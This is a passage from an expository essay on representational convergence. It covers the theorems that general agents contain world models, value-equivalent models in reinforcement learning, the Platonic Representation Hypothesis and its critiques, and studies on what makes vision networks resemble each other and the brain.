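The successful animals were "veridical" only in a modest sense. Most split the 11 levels into five and six, so they could see only whether a pool had more or less of the resource. The result also depends on the payoffs being fairly smooth, so that similar amounts have similar value. Berke and colleagues accept that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than goals could devote a separate dimension to each goal. For example, a frog with one sense for egg-laying water and another for feeding water could keep both distorted codes.

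Psychologists disagree about whether a person's current goal can change what they see. Schaffner and colleagues' experiments with striped patches suggest that reward can make perception more precise for the stimuli that matter, but only after training. This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that perception can't change as quickly as goals do. A frog that spent months laying eggs and then months feeding might have time to adjust its code for each season.

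Another reason a sense can't always be tuned to payoff, Martínez argues in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, is that it may lack the necessary information. Some bark beetles choose trees by smell and bark colour. In Martínez's model, odours range from 0 to 1, and the best odour is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones. The beetle learns the bark colour by sight, so its sense of smell has to sort odours into four classes without that information. An ordered code earned 0.66, because it let the beetle look for weak odours on dark trees and strong ones on light trees, while the best code tuned to payoff earned 0.44.

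The comparison somewhat favours the ordered code, because the beetles with payoff codes seem to prefer the same classes of odour on every tree. The frogs in the table and the animals in Berke's simulations could always adjust their preferences, so this bias doesn't explain why ordered codes did better there. Martínez also found that the ordered code won only if the best odours for the two kinds of tree were more than about 0.15 apart, which agrees with Berke's finding that similar goals do little to favour accuracy.

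Even Hoffman's examples of things that are best in moderation usually involve more than one payoff function. An animal short of salt benefits from a salty meal, while one that has just eaten too much salt needs a salt-free one. An animal that saw very salty and salt-free food as the same colour could not correct either problem.

Some evidence suggests that real visual systems are built for general use. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) used artificial networks to predict how neurons in mice respond to natural scenes. A network trained to name the objects in detailed images scored 26%. The same architecture scored 33% when trained on coarser images, which are closer to what a mouse can see, and 38% when trained to tell those coarser images apart instead of naming the objects in them. Networks trained without labels also transferred better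 to new tasks, including one in which a virtual rodent used the network's vision to find rewards. These results fit the idea that mice need one visual code for many purposes. However, using coarser images improved the prediction at least as much as changing the objective did, and networks trained on the two objectives predict primate neurons about equally well.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

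Computer scientists have proved related results about artificial agents with many goals. They describe such agents as having a world model, a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls ambiguous, since people use it for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give it a precise meaning. For them, a world model is a set of approximate values for

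P(s′ | s, a),

the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Richens and colleagues prove that we can work out an environment's probabilities from an agent's choices alone, provided both meet certain conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities. The agent must be able to see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. It must also accept goals made of up to n steps, which may include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

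The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and a robot has experience of the door but a researcher does not. For different values of k, the researcher gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a capable robot will raise its right arm when k is 2 and its left arm when k is 3. The researcher can infer from this switch that the door opens about three times in ten.

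The theorem limits the error in each estimated probability P to

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, if an agent can handle goals of 1,000 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.02. But if a transition happens once in 10,000 tries, the same agent could be wrong by nearly five times the true probability. Two very capable agents could therefore still disagree about rare events.

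An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model. If one lever is more likely than another to open a door, the agent will pull that lever, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent's choices reveal more when its goals take more steps, because it has to weigh one chain of uncertain events against another.

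They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but it did well on average. The estimated probabilities were still accurate, and became more so as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

In these results, the agent "contains" the probabilities only in the sense that someone else can reconstruct them from its choices, much as a probe can read a feature out of a network. The results don't show that the agent stores the probabilities in a usable form or consults them when it plans.

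*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole state of the world. The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can succeed only if its choices reflect how those states behave. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, a learner that only has to predict or control the readings of the camera pointed at a sheet of paper never needs to separate the brightness of the light from the shade of the paper.

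### One goal in many environments

An agent may also need broad knowledge because its surroundings change, even if its goal doesn't. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has a single measure of success and must make good decisions after many different changes to its environment. The agent is told what has changed but can't retrain.

Suppose that a doctor gives a drug whenever infection is more likely than not, and that r is the usual share of patients with the infection. An accident then infects a randomly chosen share q of all the patients. The chance that a patient is infected is now

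q + (1 − q) · r.

If the doctor starts giving everyone the drug when q reaches 0.2, this chance must be one half, so r is 0.375. The doctor's responses to other changes reveal causes. If a broken heater raises every patient's temperature, a good doctor stops treating a high temperature as a sign of infection, but doesn't conclude that the heater has infected anyone. The doctor must therefore know that infection causes a high temperature, not the other way round.

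Richens and Everitt can combine many such changes to recover the causes and probabilities of all the variables that influence the agent's success, except in some finely balanced cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is only approximate and may miss weak causes. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its success, which is true of a diagnosis but not of most actions. They expect the proof would also work without this assumption.

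The agent's model covers only what matters to its one goal, so it would leave out the colour of the hospital walls unless the colour affected the patients. An agent learns more about causes by pursuing one goal in many environments than by pursuing many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other.

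### Models that only have to predict value

Engineers can take advantage of what an agent doesn't need to know. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the value v(s) of a state is the total reward the agent expects from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent can estimate values by repeating the Bellman update,

new v(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

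where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and a is the action that the agent's policy chooses. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. An agent with limited capacity can then use a simpler model without performing worse. Grimm argues that this principle helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which plays chess, Go and video games. By contrast, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out, traditional methods ignore how the agent will use its model and may spend effort on irrelevant details.

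For example, suppose a corridor leads to three rooms with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rooms are worth 10, 10 and 0. The average value is 8. A model with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 also gives 8, so it is value equivalent for this task, although it is badly wrong about the first two rooms. If we add a task in which only the first room is worth anything, again 10, the true average is 5 but the wrong model gives 1.

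Each value function supplies one equation about the probabilities. The two tasks require that

p₁ + p₂ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.5.

Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, the only solution is the true one. Adding a task in which the rooms are worth 20, 20 and 0 would have been useless, because it only doubles the first equation. In larger environments too, even a thousand goals can leave most of the probabilities undetermined if the goals all depend on the same few combinations of states.

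### How far broad goals restrict a learner

The simulations and theorems fit a pattern in which narrow interests leave many representations open and broad ones rule more of them out. The multitask hypothesis applies similar reasoning to neural networks. But breadth is the variety of distinctions that matter to the learner, and many goals may involve the same few distinctions. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of well-chosen goals, and two very different payoff functions were enough in Berke's simulations.

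Learners with narrow interests can come to represent different things, but they don't have to. Zhong and colleagues exposed mice to textured corridors, and the mice learned to distinguish the textures without any reward. Two learners that acquire features this way might represent the same things even if they use those features for different purposes. A shared inductive bias could also lead learners to represent the same things.

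The theorems also assume part of the agreement they seem to explain. Richens and colleagues start with a list of states and define every goal in terms of it. If two agents are competent at enough of these goals, their choices must reflect nearly the same probabilities. But an agent whose goals depend on a different division of the world need not be competent at enough of these goals for the theorems to apply. For example, a tick that feeds on deer and dogs alike has no goal that requires it to tell them apart.

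Agents that pass every test might still organize what they know differently. One could store the rooms of a building by their position and another by what people do in them. If both could work out the same probabilities, they would make the same choices in the researcher's bets, but they would differ in which rooms they represent as similar. The theorems are therefore better evidence that capable agents share information than that they encode it in the same way. The simulations do concern which things are represented as similar, but only for a single quantity and a handful of colours.

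In James's Vatican, the dog and the custodian both have to find the door, walk around the pedestals and avoid bumping into visitors. These goals depend on many of the same facts about the room, so both probably represent its layout fairly accurately. None of these goals depends on the style of the statues or the smells at their bases, so the dog and the custodian can differ as much as James supposed in how they represent those features.

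## Whether neural networks converge on the same representation

Some language models learn only from text, and some vision models learn only from photographs. If one of each came to represent the world in a similar way, the world they share would explain their agreement much better than it explains agreement between two breeds of dog. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data and objectives, including language and vision models, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. In the analogy, text and photographs are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that casts them.

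### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compared the models' patterns of similarity by checking which items each model places close together. In a collection of n pictures with captions, we take one picture and find the k pictures closest to it in the vision model. We then take its caption and find the k closest captions in the language model. The score for that item is

(number of items on both lists) / k,

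and the average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose that the pictures show a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car, a truck and a ship, and that k is 2. The vision model places the dog closest to the wolf and the cat. The caption describes the dog as asleep on a back seat, so the language model places it closest to the cat and the car. The lists share one item out of two, so the dog scores 0.5. This is barely better than chance. If the language model picked two of the other five items at random, each of the vision model's choices would have a 2/5 chance of being among them. In general, the chance level is

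k / (n − 1).

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 image-recognition tasks had representations more similar to one another, while the weak models' representations varied. Many of the 78 had trained on artificial images, so the weak models may have differed partly because their training images did. The models also varied in architecture and objective, and the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

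The team then used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16. With k = 10, this means that two lists of neighbours shared 1.6 items on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance (10 × 10/1,023). Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. In another test, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores.

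### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge partly because they have to do more and more tasks, and fewer representations can support many tasks than a few. Common training objectives already combine many tasks. Predicting the next word, for example, requires grammar in some places and facts in others. But, as with the frog's goals, an extra task narrows the choice of representation only if it depends on a distinction that the others did not.

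Another argument for convergence is based on capacity. If a single best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to compute it, while two small networks may each fall short in a different way. But if several representations are equally good, like the rotated codes for the lamp and the ball, a larger network may have more of them available.

The third cause that Huh and colleagues propose, simplicity bias, could settle such ties. They suppose that it is stronger in larger networks. But it is an inductive bias, so to the extent that it explains the convergence, networks represent things alike because they are similar learners. Huh and colleagues suggest that the laws of nature may be simple too, in which case the bias would lead networks towards the truth. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and favour designs that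 suit existing computer chips. Both habits could make networks alike for reasons unrelated to the world they represent.

### Similarity from co-occurrence

These causes might explain why networks converge, but not which representation they converge on. Huh and colleagues worked out one possible answer for contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random.

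Imagine the world as a sequence of separate events. Let P(a) be how often event a occurs, and let P(a, b) be the probability that two events from the same short stretch of time are a and b. Half of the learner's training pairs come from the same stretch, and the other half consist of two events drawn independently. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a pair came from the same stretch are

P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)).

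Suppose that the learner gives each event a vector f and uses the product f(a) · f(b) as its estimate of the logarithm of these odds. It then does best when

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which is positive when the two events occur together more often than they would by chance. If dogs make up 10% of events and leashes 5%, then 0.5% of pairs would be a dog and a leash by chance. If 4% of pairs actually are, the ratio is 8 and the pointwise mutual information is log 8, or about 2.1. Changing the mix of training pairs only adds the same constant to every product.

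Researchers call the table of products for all pairs of events a kernel. The kernel also fixes the distances between vectors, since

|f(a) − f(b)|² = f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) − 2 f(a) · f(b).

The statistics of experience therefore determine this learner's whole pattern of similarities. This is close to Spencer's law, with a correction for how common each event is.

Suppose one learner receives a photograph of each event and another receives a sentence about it. If every event has its own photograph and its own sentence, the photographs of the dog and the leash occur together just as often as the sentences about them. Both learners see the same co-occurrence frequencies, so they learn the same kernel.

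The argument fails if observations lose information. Suppose that red vans, blue vans and letters each make up 10% of events. A red van and a letter make up 4% of pairs, four times the chance level, while a blue van and a letter make up 1%, the chance level. If the sentences mention only "a van", the second learner finds that vans and letters occur together at 2.5 times the chance level. More sentences of the same kind won't help it separate red vans from blue ones.

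Both learners must also have this objective and use the same time window to decide which events count as occurring together. With a one-second window, distant lightning and its thunder hardly ever occur together, but with a twenty-second window they often do. The derivation also leaves out interest. A learner that seeks out some events, or gives errors on them more weight, need not reach the same kernel when its capacity is limited. Even without these complications, an exact match requires unlimited data, enough numbers in each vector and a condition, which Huh and colleagues call "somewhat strict", on how strongly events cluster in time.

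"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea on colours. One arrangement placed colours in space according to how often each pair occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs. Another placed 20 colour words using vectors from language models. Both roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. As with James's hundred beings, the agreement may partly reflect a shared faculty, here human colour vision, because people chose the colour words and engineers designed cameras to suit human eyes.

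### Correcting similarity scores for size

Large networks can seem to agree more just because they are large, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show. One reason is width, the number of entries in each vector. A popular measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two networks' kernels across all pairs of inputs. Suppose that two networks assign purely random vectors of d numbers to n inputs. Some of the first network's numbers will rise and fall with some of the second's by luck. CKA in effect adds up the squares of these accidental correlations, and squares can't cancel out. The expected score is roughly

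d / (n + d),

so two unrelated networks with 1,024 numbers per vector would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Real networks' numbers are not independent of one another, which usually makes the inflation smaller. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem, because its chance level depends on k and n but not on d.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, and the highest of 1,000 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

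To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then find the highest score over all pairs of layers again. They repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected version of an original score s is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or 0 if s is below t. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.20.

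They applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same Wikipedia pictures. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the mutual nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

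Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall pattern of distances would also have the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues had emphasized the nearest-neighbour score because CKA showed only a weak trend, and the nearest-neighbour trend is the one that survived the correction.

### Neighbours and distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis combines two contrasts. CKA is global and depends on distances, while the nearest-neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are close. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these contrasts in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. For each model, they found the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. They then counted how many of these links two models shared, ignoring the links' lengths. This score also rose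 with the models' capacity after correction, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the set of links always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so the new score is partly local and the two scores were bound to be related.

The result about distances is more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

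exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and for almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the average scores fell to about 83%, 35% and 6% of their original level, and the local scores fell at similar rates. A stricter test will always lower the score, but the rise with capacity also flattened. More capable models agreed more about which items belong together without agreeing nearly as much about how far apart they are.

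### Larger collections

A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only one or two that are at all like a given picture, so two models can give it the same neighbours because there are no better candidates. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models might match it to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model might match it to a car in the same pose, and the language model to a caption about the same make.

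When the team kept k at 10 and increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the text–image score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but two lists of ten now shared less than a tenth of an item on average. When k was set to 1% of the collection instead, the score stayed stable. The models therefore agree on broad groups of similar items but not on the closest matches within them.

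Koepke and colleagues checked whether ten neighbours out of 15 million is too strict a test, as a defender of the Platonic hypothesis could argue. They compared pairs of language models and pairs of vision models in the same way, and the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Some of these pairs were very closely related, such as two sizes of the same language model, so they set a high standard. But the comparison shows that a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate all agreement.

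Pictures and captions also don't come in unique pairs outside research datasets. When Koepke and colleagues added several captions for each picture, or several pictures for each caption, the usual scores fell. They consider this a weakness of the measure, because a caption's nearest neighbours may then be other captions for the same picture.

Poor captions could also explain the disagreement, so the team had another model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from 1,000 categories. Agreement improved with longer descriptions, then levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. The table compares text–image agreement with the agreement between different vision models.

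| What the measure compares | Text–image agreement as a share of agreement between vision models |
|---|---|
| CKA, which mostly reflects the main directions of variation | 83–92% |
| The order of distances among all the pictures | 51–58% |
| The order of distances within each category | 77–85% |
| The order of distances between category averages | At most 84% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse organization but arrange the details differently, and compare them to animals with different Umwelten, in Uexküll's sense. The falling nearest-neighbour scores support this conclusion, but the table supports it less well. Agreement within categories was about as close to its ceiling as agreement between categories, and the largest gap was in the order of distances among all the pictures, so the models differ in more than fine detail.

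Alexei Efros, a member of Koepke's team, advised three of the four people who proposed the Platonic hypothesis. He points out in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design. He argues that most data can't be translated so easily, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Phillip Isola, who led Huh's team, replies that scientists look for universals, so cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. Looking for universals is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but a claim that networks in general are converging also has to account for the cases where they don't.

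### Newer language models

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. When they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not follow the older models' trend. They were more capable but hardly more similar to the vision model. The trend partly continued when the team measured ability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion.

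The Wikipedia captions may be part of the problem, because many are short and say little about what the picture shows. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) uses several sets of captions to test whether 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test correlate with their agreement with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions by human writers. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. The content of the captions therefore seems to matter more than their length.

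This weakens the claim that convergence has stopped, but it doesn't show that the strongest models are still converging. The 21 models include some old and weak ones, which could produce a correlation even if agreement had levelled off among the best. Ability in school mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. The experiment also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so it measured the same broad kind of agreement as the original study.

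It does help interpret the score of 0.16. With good captions, the agreement between separately trained language and vision models rose above 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5, still far from a perfect score of 1. By this measure, a language model and a vision model have more than half as much in common as two vision models do.

### Agreement and reality

Even perfect agreement would not show that networks had discovered the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that different models share structure, but they distinguish this from four stronger claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it reflects reality at the most fundamental level. They argue only against the last, which they take to be the Platonic hypothesis.

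One of Ramidi and Scharp's examples is the word "dragon". English and Portuguese models both place it near the words for serpents and monsters, and a vision model would place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents. Since dragons don't exist, Ramidi and Scharp explain the agreement by what people write and draw, rather than by dragons themselves. Words and images occur together in certain patterns because people experience things together in those patterns, so the structure the models share reflects the world as humans experience it.

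Huh and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis concerns whatever events produce the data, and that telling stories about dragons is a real event. Some of their language supports this modest reading. But this reading makes the agreement between text and pictures less impressive, because the same people produced both.

Ramidi and Scharp also use the puzzle of green and grue to argue that our familiar categories may not be the fundamental ones. The derivation from co-occurrence can't settle whether they are. A learner given each stone's colour and time of examination would reach the same kernel as one given its grueness and the time, because the two descriptions carry the same information. Even perfect agreement between them would therefore give no reason to think that green is more real than grue.

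An older problem is how to determine what a single internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a state that dogs normally activate but that a horse in poor light can also activate. Fodor asked why the state should count as representing dogs and responding to the horse by mistake, rather than as correctly representing anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light. Two networks could agree perfectly, including in their response to the horse, so their agreement can't settle which interpretation is right.

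Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If later layers use it to produce the answer "dog", and training corrects that answer when the animal is a horse, we have some reason to say that the state represents dogs. Similarity scores don't measure representation in this causal sense.

### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are a useful comparison because much of their data comes from simulations of atoms rather than from what people choose to write or photograph. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms as input, and others take strings of letters that list a molecule's atoms and bonds.

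Models of these two kinds agreed more about small molecules than language and vision models had agreed about captioned pictures. The molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so a string that left out the shape lost little information. This fits the derivation's assumption that each event has one observation of each kind. Models that were better at predicting the energy of a material were also more similar to the best model. But when the team arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, they tended to group by training data more than by architecture. Shared physics therefore isn't the only explanation for their agreement.

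The team then tested models trained mainly on materials with molecules unlike anything in their training data. Compared with their results on familiar materials, the models agreed less about which molecules were close neighbours, but their overall patterns of similarity matched better. Nearly all the models had fallen back on representations that contained little information. For example, if two models represented only the number of atoms in each molecule, their patterns of similarity would match perfectly, even though neither could distinguish between molecules with the same number of atoms.

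Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to limits in the models' training data and inductive biases. On familiar materials, by contrast, the strong models agreed closely and the weak ones differed. Models can therefore score as highly similar because they have learned the same facts or because they are missing the same ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to measure how much information the representations contain and how well the models predict.

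## Which factor makes networks alike: data, objective or architecture

Two networks might form similar representations because they had similar data, objectives or architectures. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four components of a learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. Engineers choose all four, so they can change one and keep the others fixed, which nobody could do with James's dogs and custodians.

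Training networks from scratch is expensive, however, so most researchers compare existing ones, which often differ in data, objective and architecture all at once. Among the 64 vision models that Ciernik and colleagues (2025) collected in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, only those that learned from pictures with captions had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on a dataset with 21,000 categories had learned from labels. Comparing such models can mislead researchers about which factor matters. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, transformers at first matched human behaviour better than convolutional networks did, but the advantage disappeared among recent architectures. Many older convolutional networks gain less from large amounts of data than newer ones do.

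Researchers also measure different outcomes. Some measure how much networks resemble one another, some test whether the resemblance holds from one set of images to the next, and some compare networks with brains. A factor that matters for one of these outcomes may not matter for the others.

### Dimensions that recur across networks

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's pattern of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions, making 8,100 in all. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might have high scores for animals, and another for red things. They then matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with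 its matches, corrected for chance.

The highest universality was 0.54, about 64% as high as the agreement between independent runs of the same model. Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by kind. But the universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's overall pattern of similarities than the others.

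To find out what makes a model's dimensions universal, Mahner and colleagues compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Models | Size of the effect | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | 7% of the variation | 0.33 |
| Type of task | 23 | 60% of the variation | below 0.001 |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 | 1.8 standard deviations | 0.065 |
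| Whether training used captions | 9 | 38% of the variation | 0.43 |
| 1,000 or 21,000 training categories | 12 | 0.2 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

The comparison of tasks began with 25 networks that had the same architecture and training images, but the test left out two that were the only ones of their type. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simpler image-processing tasks, such as removing noise, had the least.

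Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. But several of their groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect. The difference between methods of learning without labels had a p-value of 0.013 before it was multiplied by five to correct for making five comparisons. Even for architecture, the 95% confidence interval extends to 29% of the variation. The data also varied less than the tasks did. Seven networks trained on different collections of captioned pictures had unusually similar universality scores, but all seven collections came from the web.

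Universality can also hide differences between families of networks. Imagine five convolutional networks and five transformers. All ten represent whether a picture shows an animal, but only the convolutional networks represent texture and only the transformers represent outline. The animal dimension recurs in all nine other networks, and the texture and outline dimensions each recur in four. Every network therefore has the same average universality,

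(1 + 4/9) / 2 = 0.72.

Architecture has no effect on this average, but it determines whether a network represents texture or outline. Mahner's collection had about twice as many convolutional networks as transformers, so a large difference of this kind would have raised the convolutional networks' scores. Comparing the networks directly is a better test.

### Families of networks

*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) makes this comparison directly and finds that architecture is the main predictor of how similar networks are. Its transformers formed a close cluster even though some had learned from labels, some from unlabelled images and some from captions. The convolutional networks formed a separate, looser cluster. The networks also differed in training data, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

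Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, removed that difference by using 35 models that had all trained on the same 1,000-category dataset. They measured how clearly a similarity score separates families of models by

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the similarities within families, and μ₂ and σ₂² are those between families. When the team compared the models' patterns of similarity, d′ was 3.95. It fell to 2.96 when they first rotated one model's vectors to fit the other's, and to 2.09 when they allowed any linear map. Families may therefore share much of the information that a linear probe can read while arranging it differently.

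The effect of architecture also seemed to depend on the objective. When Wu and colleagues combined several measures, supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers formed separate clusters. But self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised convolutional networks.

The choice of measure helps explain why Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found so much in common between different architectures. They tested how well a linear combination of one network's activity could predict each dimension of another's, using a set of 19 networks with different architectures, a set of nine with different tasks and a set of 20 that differed only in random seed. In each set, a small share of the dimensions recurred in nearly every network, but most were particular to one. Since this held even when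 only the seed differed, a dimension that appears in just one network need not come from its architecture or task.

### Consistency from one set of images to another

Ciernik and colleagues asked whether models that are alike on one set of images are also alike on another. Suppose three pairs of models have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on pictures of flowers, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on medical images. Every pair is less alike on the medical images, but the correlation between the two lists is 1, so the relative similarities are perfectly consistent.

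Across all pairs of the 23 datasets, the similarities between models on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.76 with their similarities on the other. The correlation was highest for pairs of self-supervised models and lowest when one model had learned from captions and the other from labels. Architecture made little difference. Models trained on captions resembled one another most, but their similarities were less consistent across datasets than those of self-supervised models.

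Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained on labels or captions become specialized for the categories in their training data, so their similarities change when those categories are missing. This is hard to confirm because objectives are bundled with datasets. The team also included only models trained on large, varied datasets, and found that less varied training data did affect consistency.

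They also found that good performance doesn't always require similar representations. Pairs of successful models tended to have similar representations on datasets limited to one subject, such as flowers, but many successful pairs did not on ImageNet, which covers many subjects. Pictures of varied subjects may offer more clues, such as the background, so models can succeed in different ways.

### Similarity to brains

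Chen and Bonner compared their networks with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Dimensions that recurred more widely across networks tended to be easier to predict from brain activity, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets of trained networks. Part of this relationship came from how strongly the networks represented each dimension, a bias that Lampinen and colleagues warn can affect comparisons with brains. After Chen and Bonner controlled for the dimensions' rank by strength, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

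In a preliminary test, networks trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most similar to the brain. But all four kinds of image are ordinary photographs. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the images much more, training one architecture from scratch on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite images or 10 million microscope images of cells. They then showed the same pictures to people and to each network, and used a linear map to predict the people's brain activity from the network's activity.

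Training on any of the three kinds of image made the networks more like the brain, but everyday photographs led to significantly higher similarity scores than satellite or cell images (p < 0.001). The difference appeared even in the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges. Training a very large version of the network on everyday photographs raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity from 0.03 to 0.09. Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised it only from 0.096 to 0.107.

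These averages are low partly because they include many places in the brain that have little to do with vision. The best-predicted place reached 0.45. The experiment is good evidence that the type of training image matters, but the team trained only one network on each type, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary with the random seed. Another limitation is that the test pictures were everyday photographs. If the test pictures were satellite images, a network trained on such images might resemble the brain of someone who had spent years studying them.

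By contrast, the choice of images mattered little in Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues' *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2025). Networks trained to label one collection of photographs were no more like the brain than networks trained to label another. The objective made a bigger difference, as networks trained to predict a language model's vector for a picture's caption were more like the brain than networks trained to predict category labels.

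The two results are compatible, because two collections of everyday photographs differ from each other far less than photographs differ from satellite images. A factor can look unimportant because the experiment hardly varied it. Data and objective are also hard to separate here, since a network that learns from captions receives information that the pictures don't contain.

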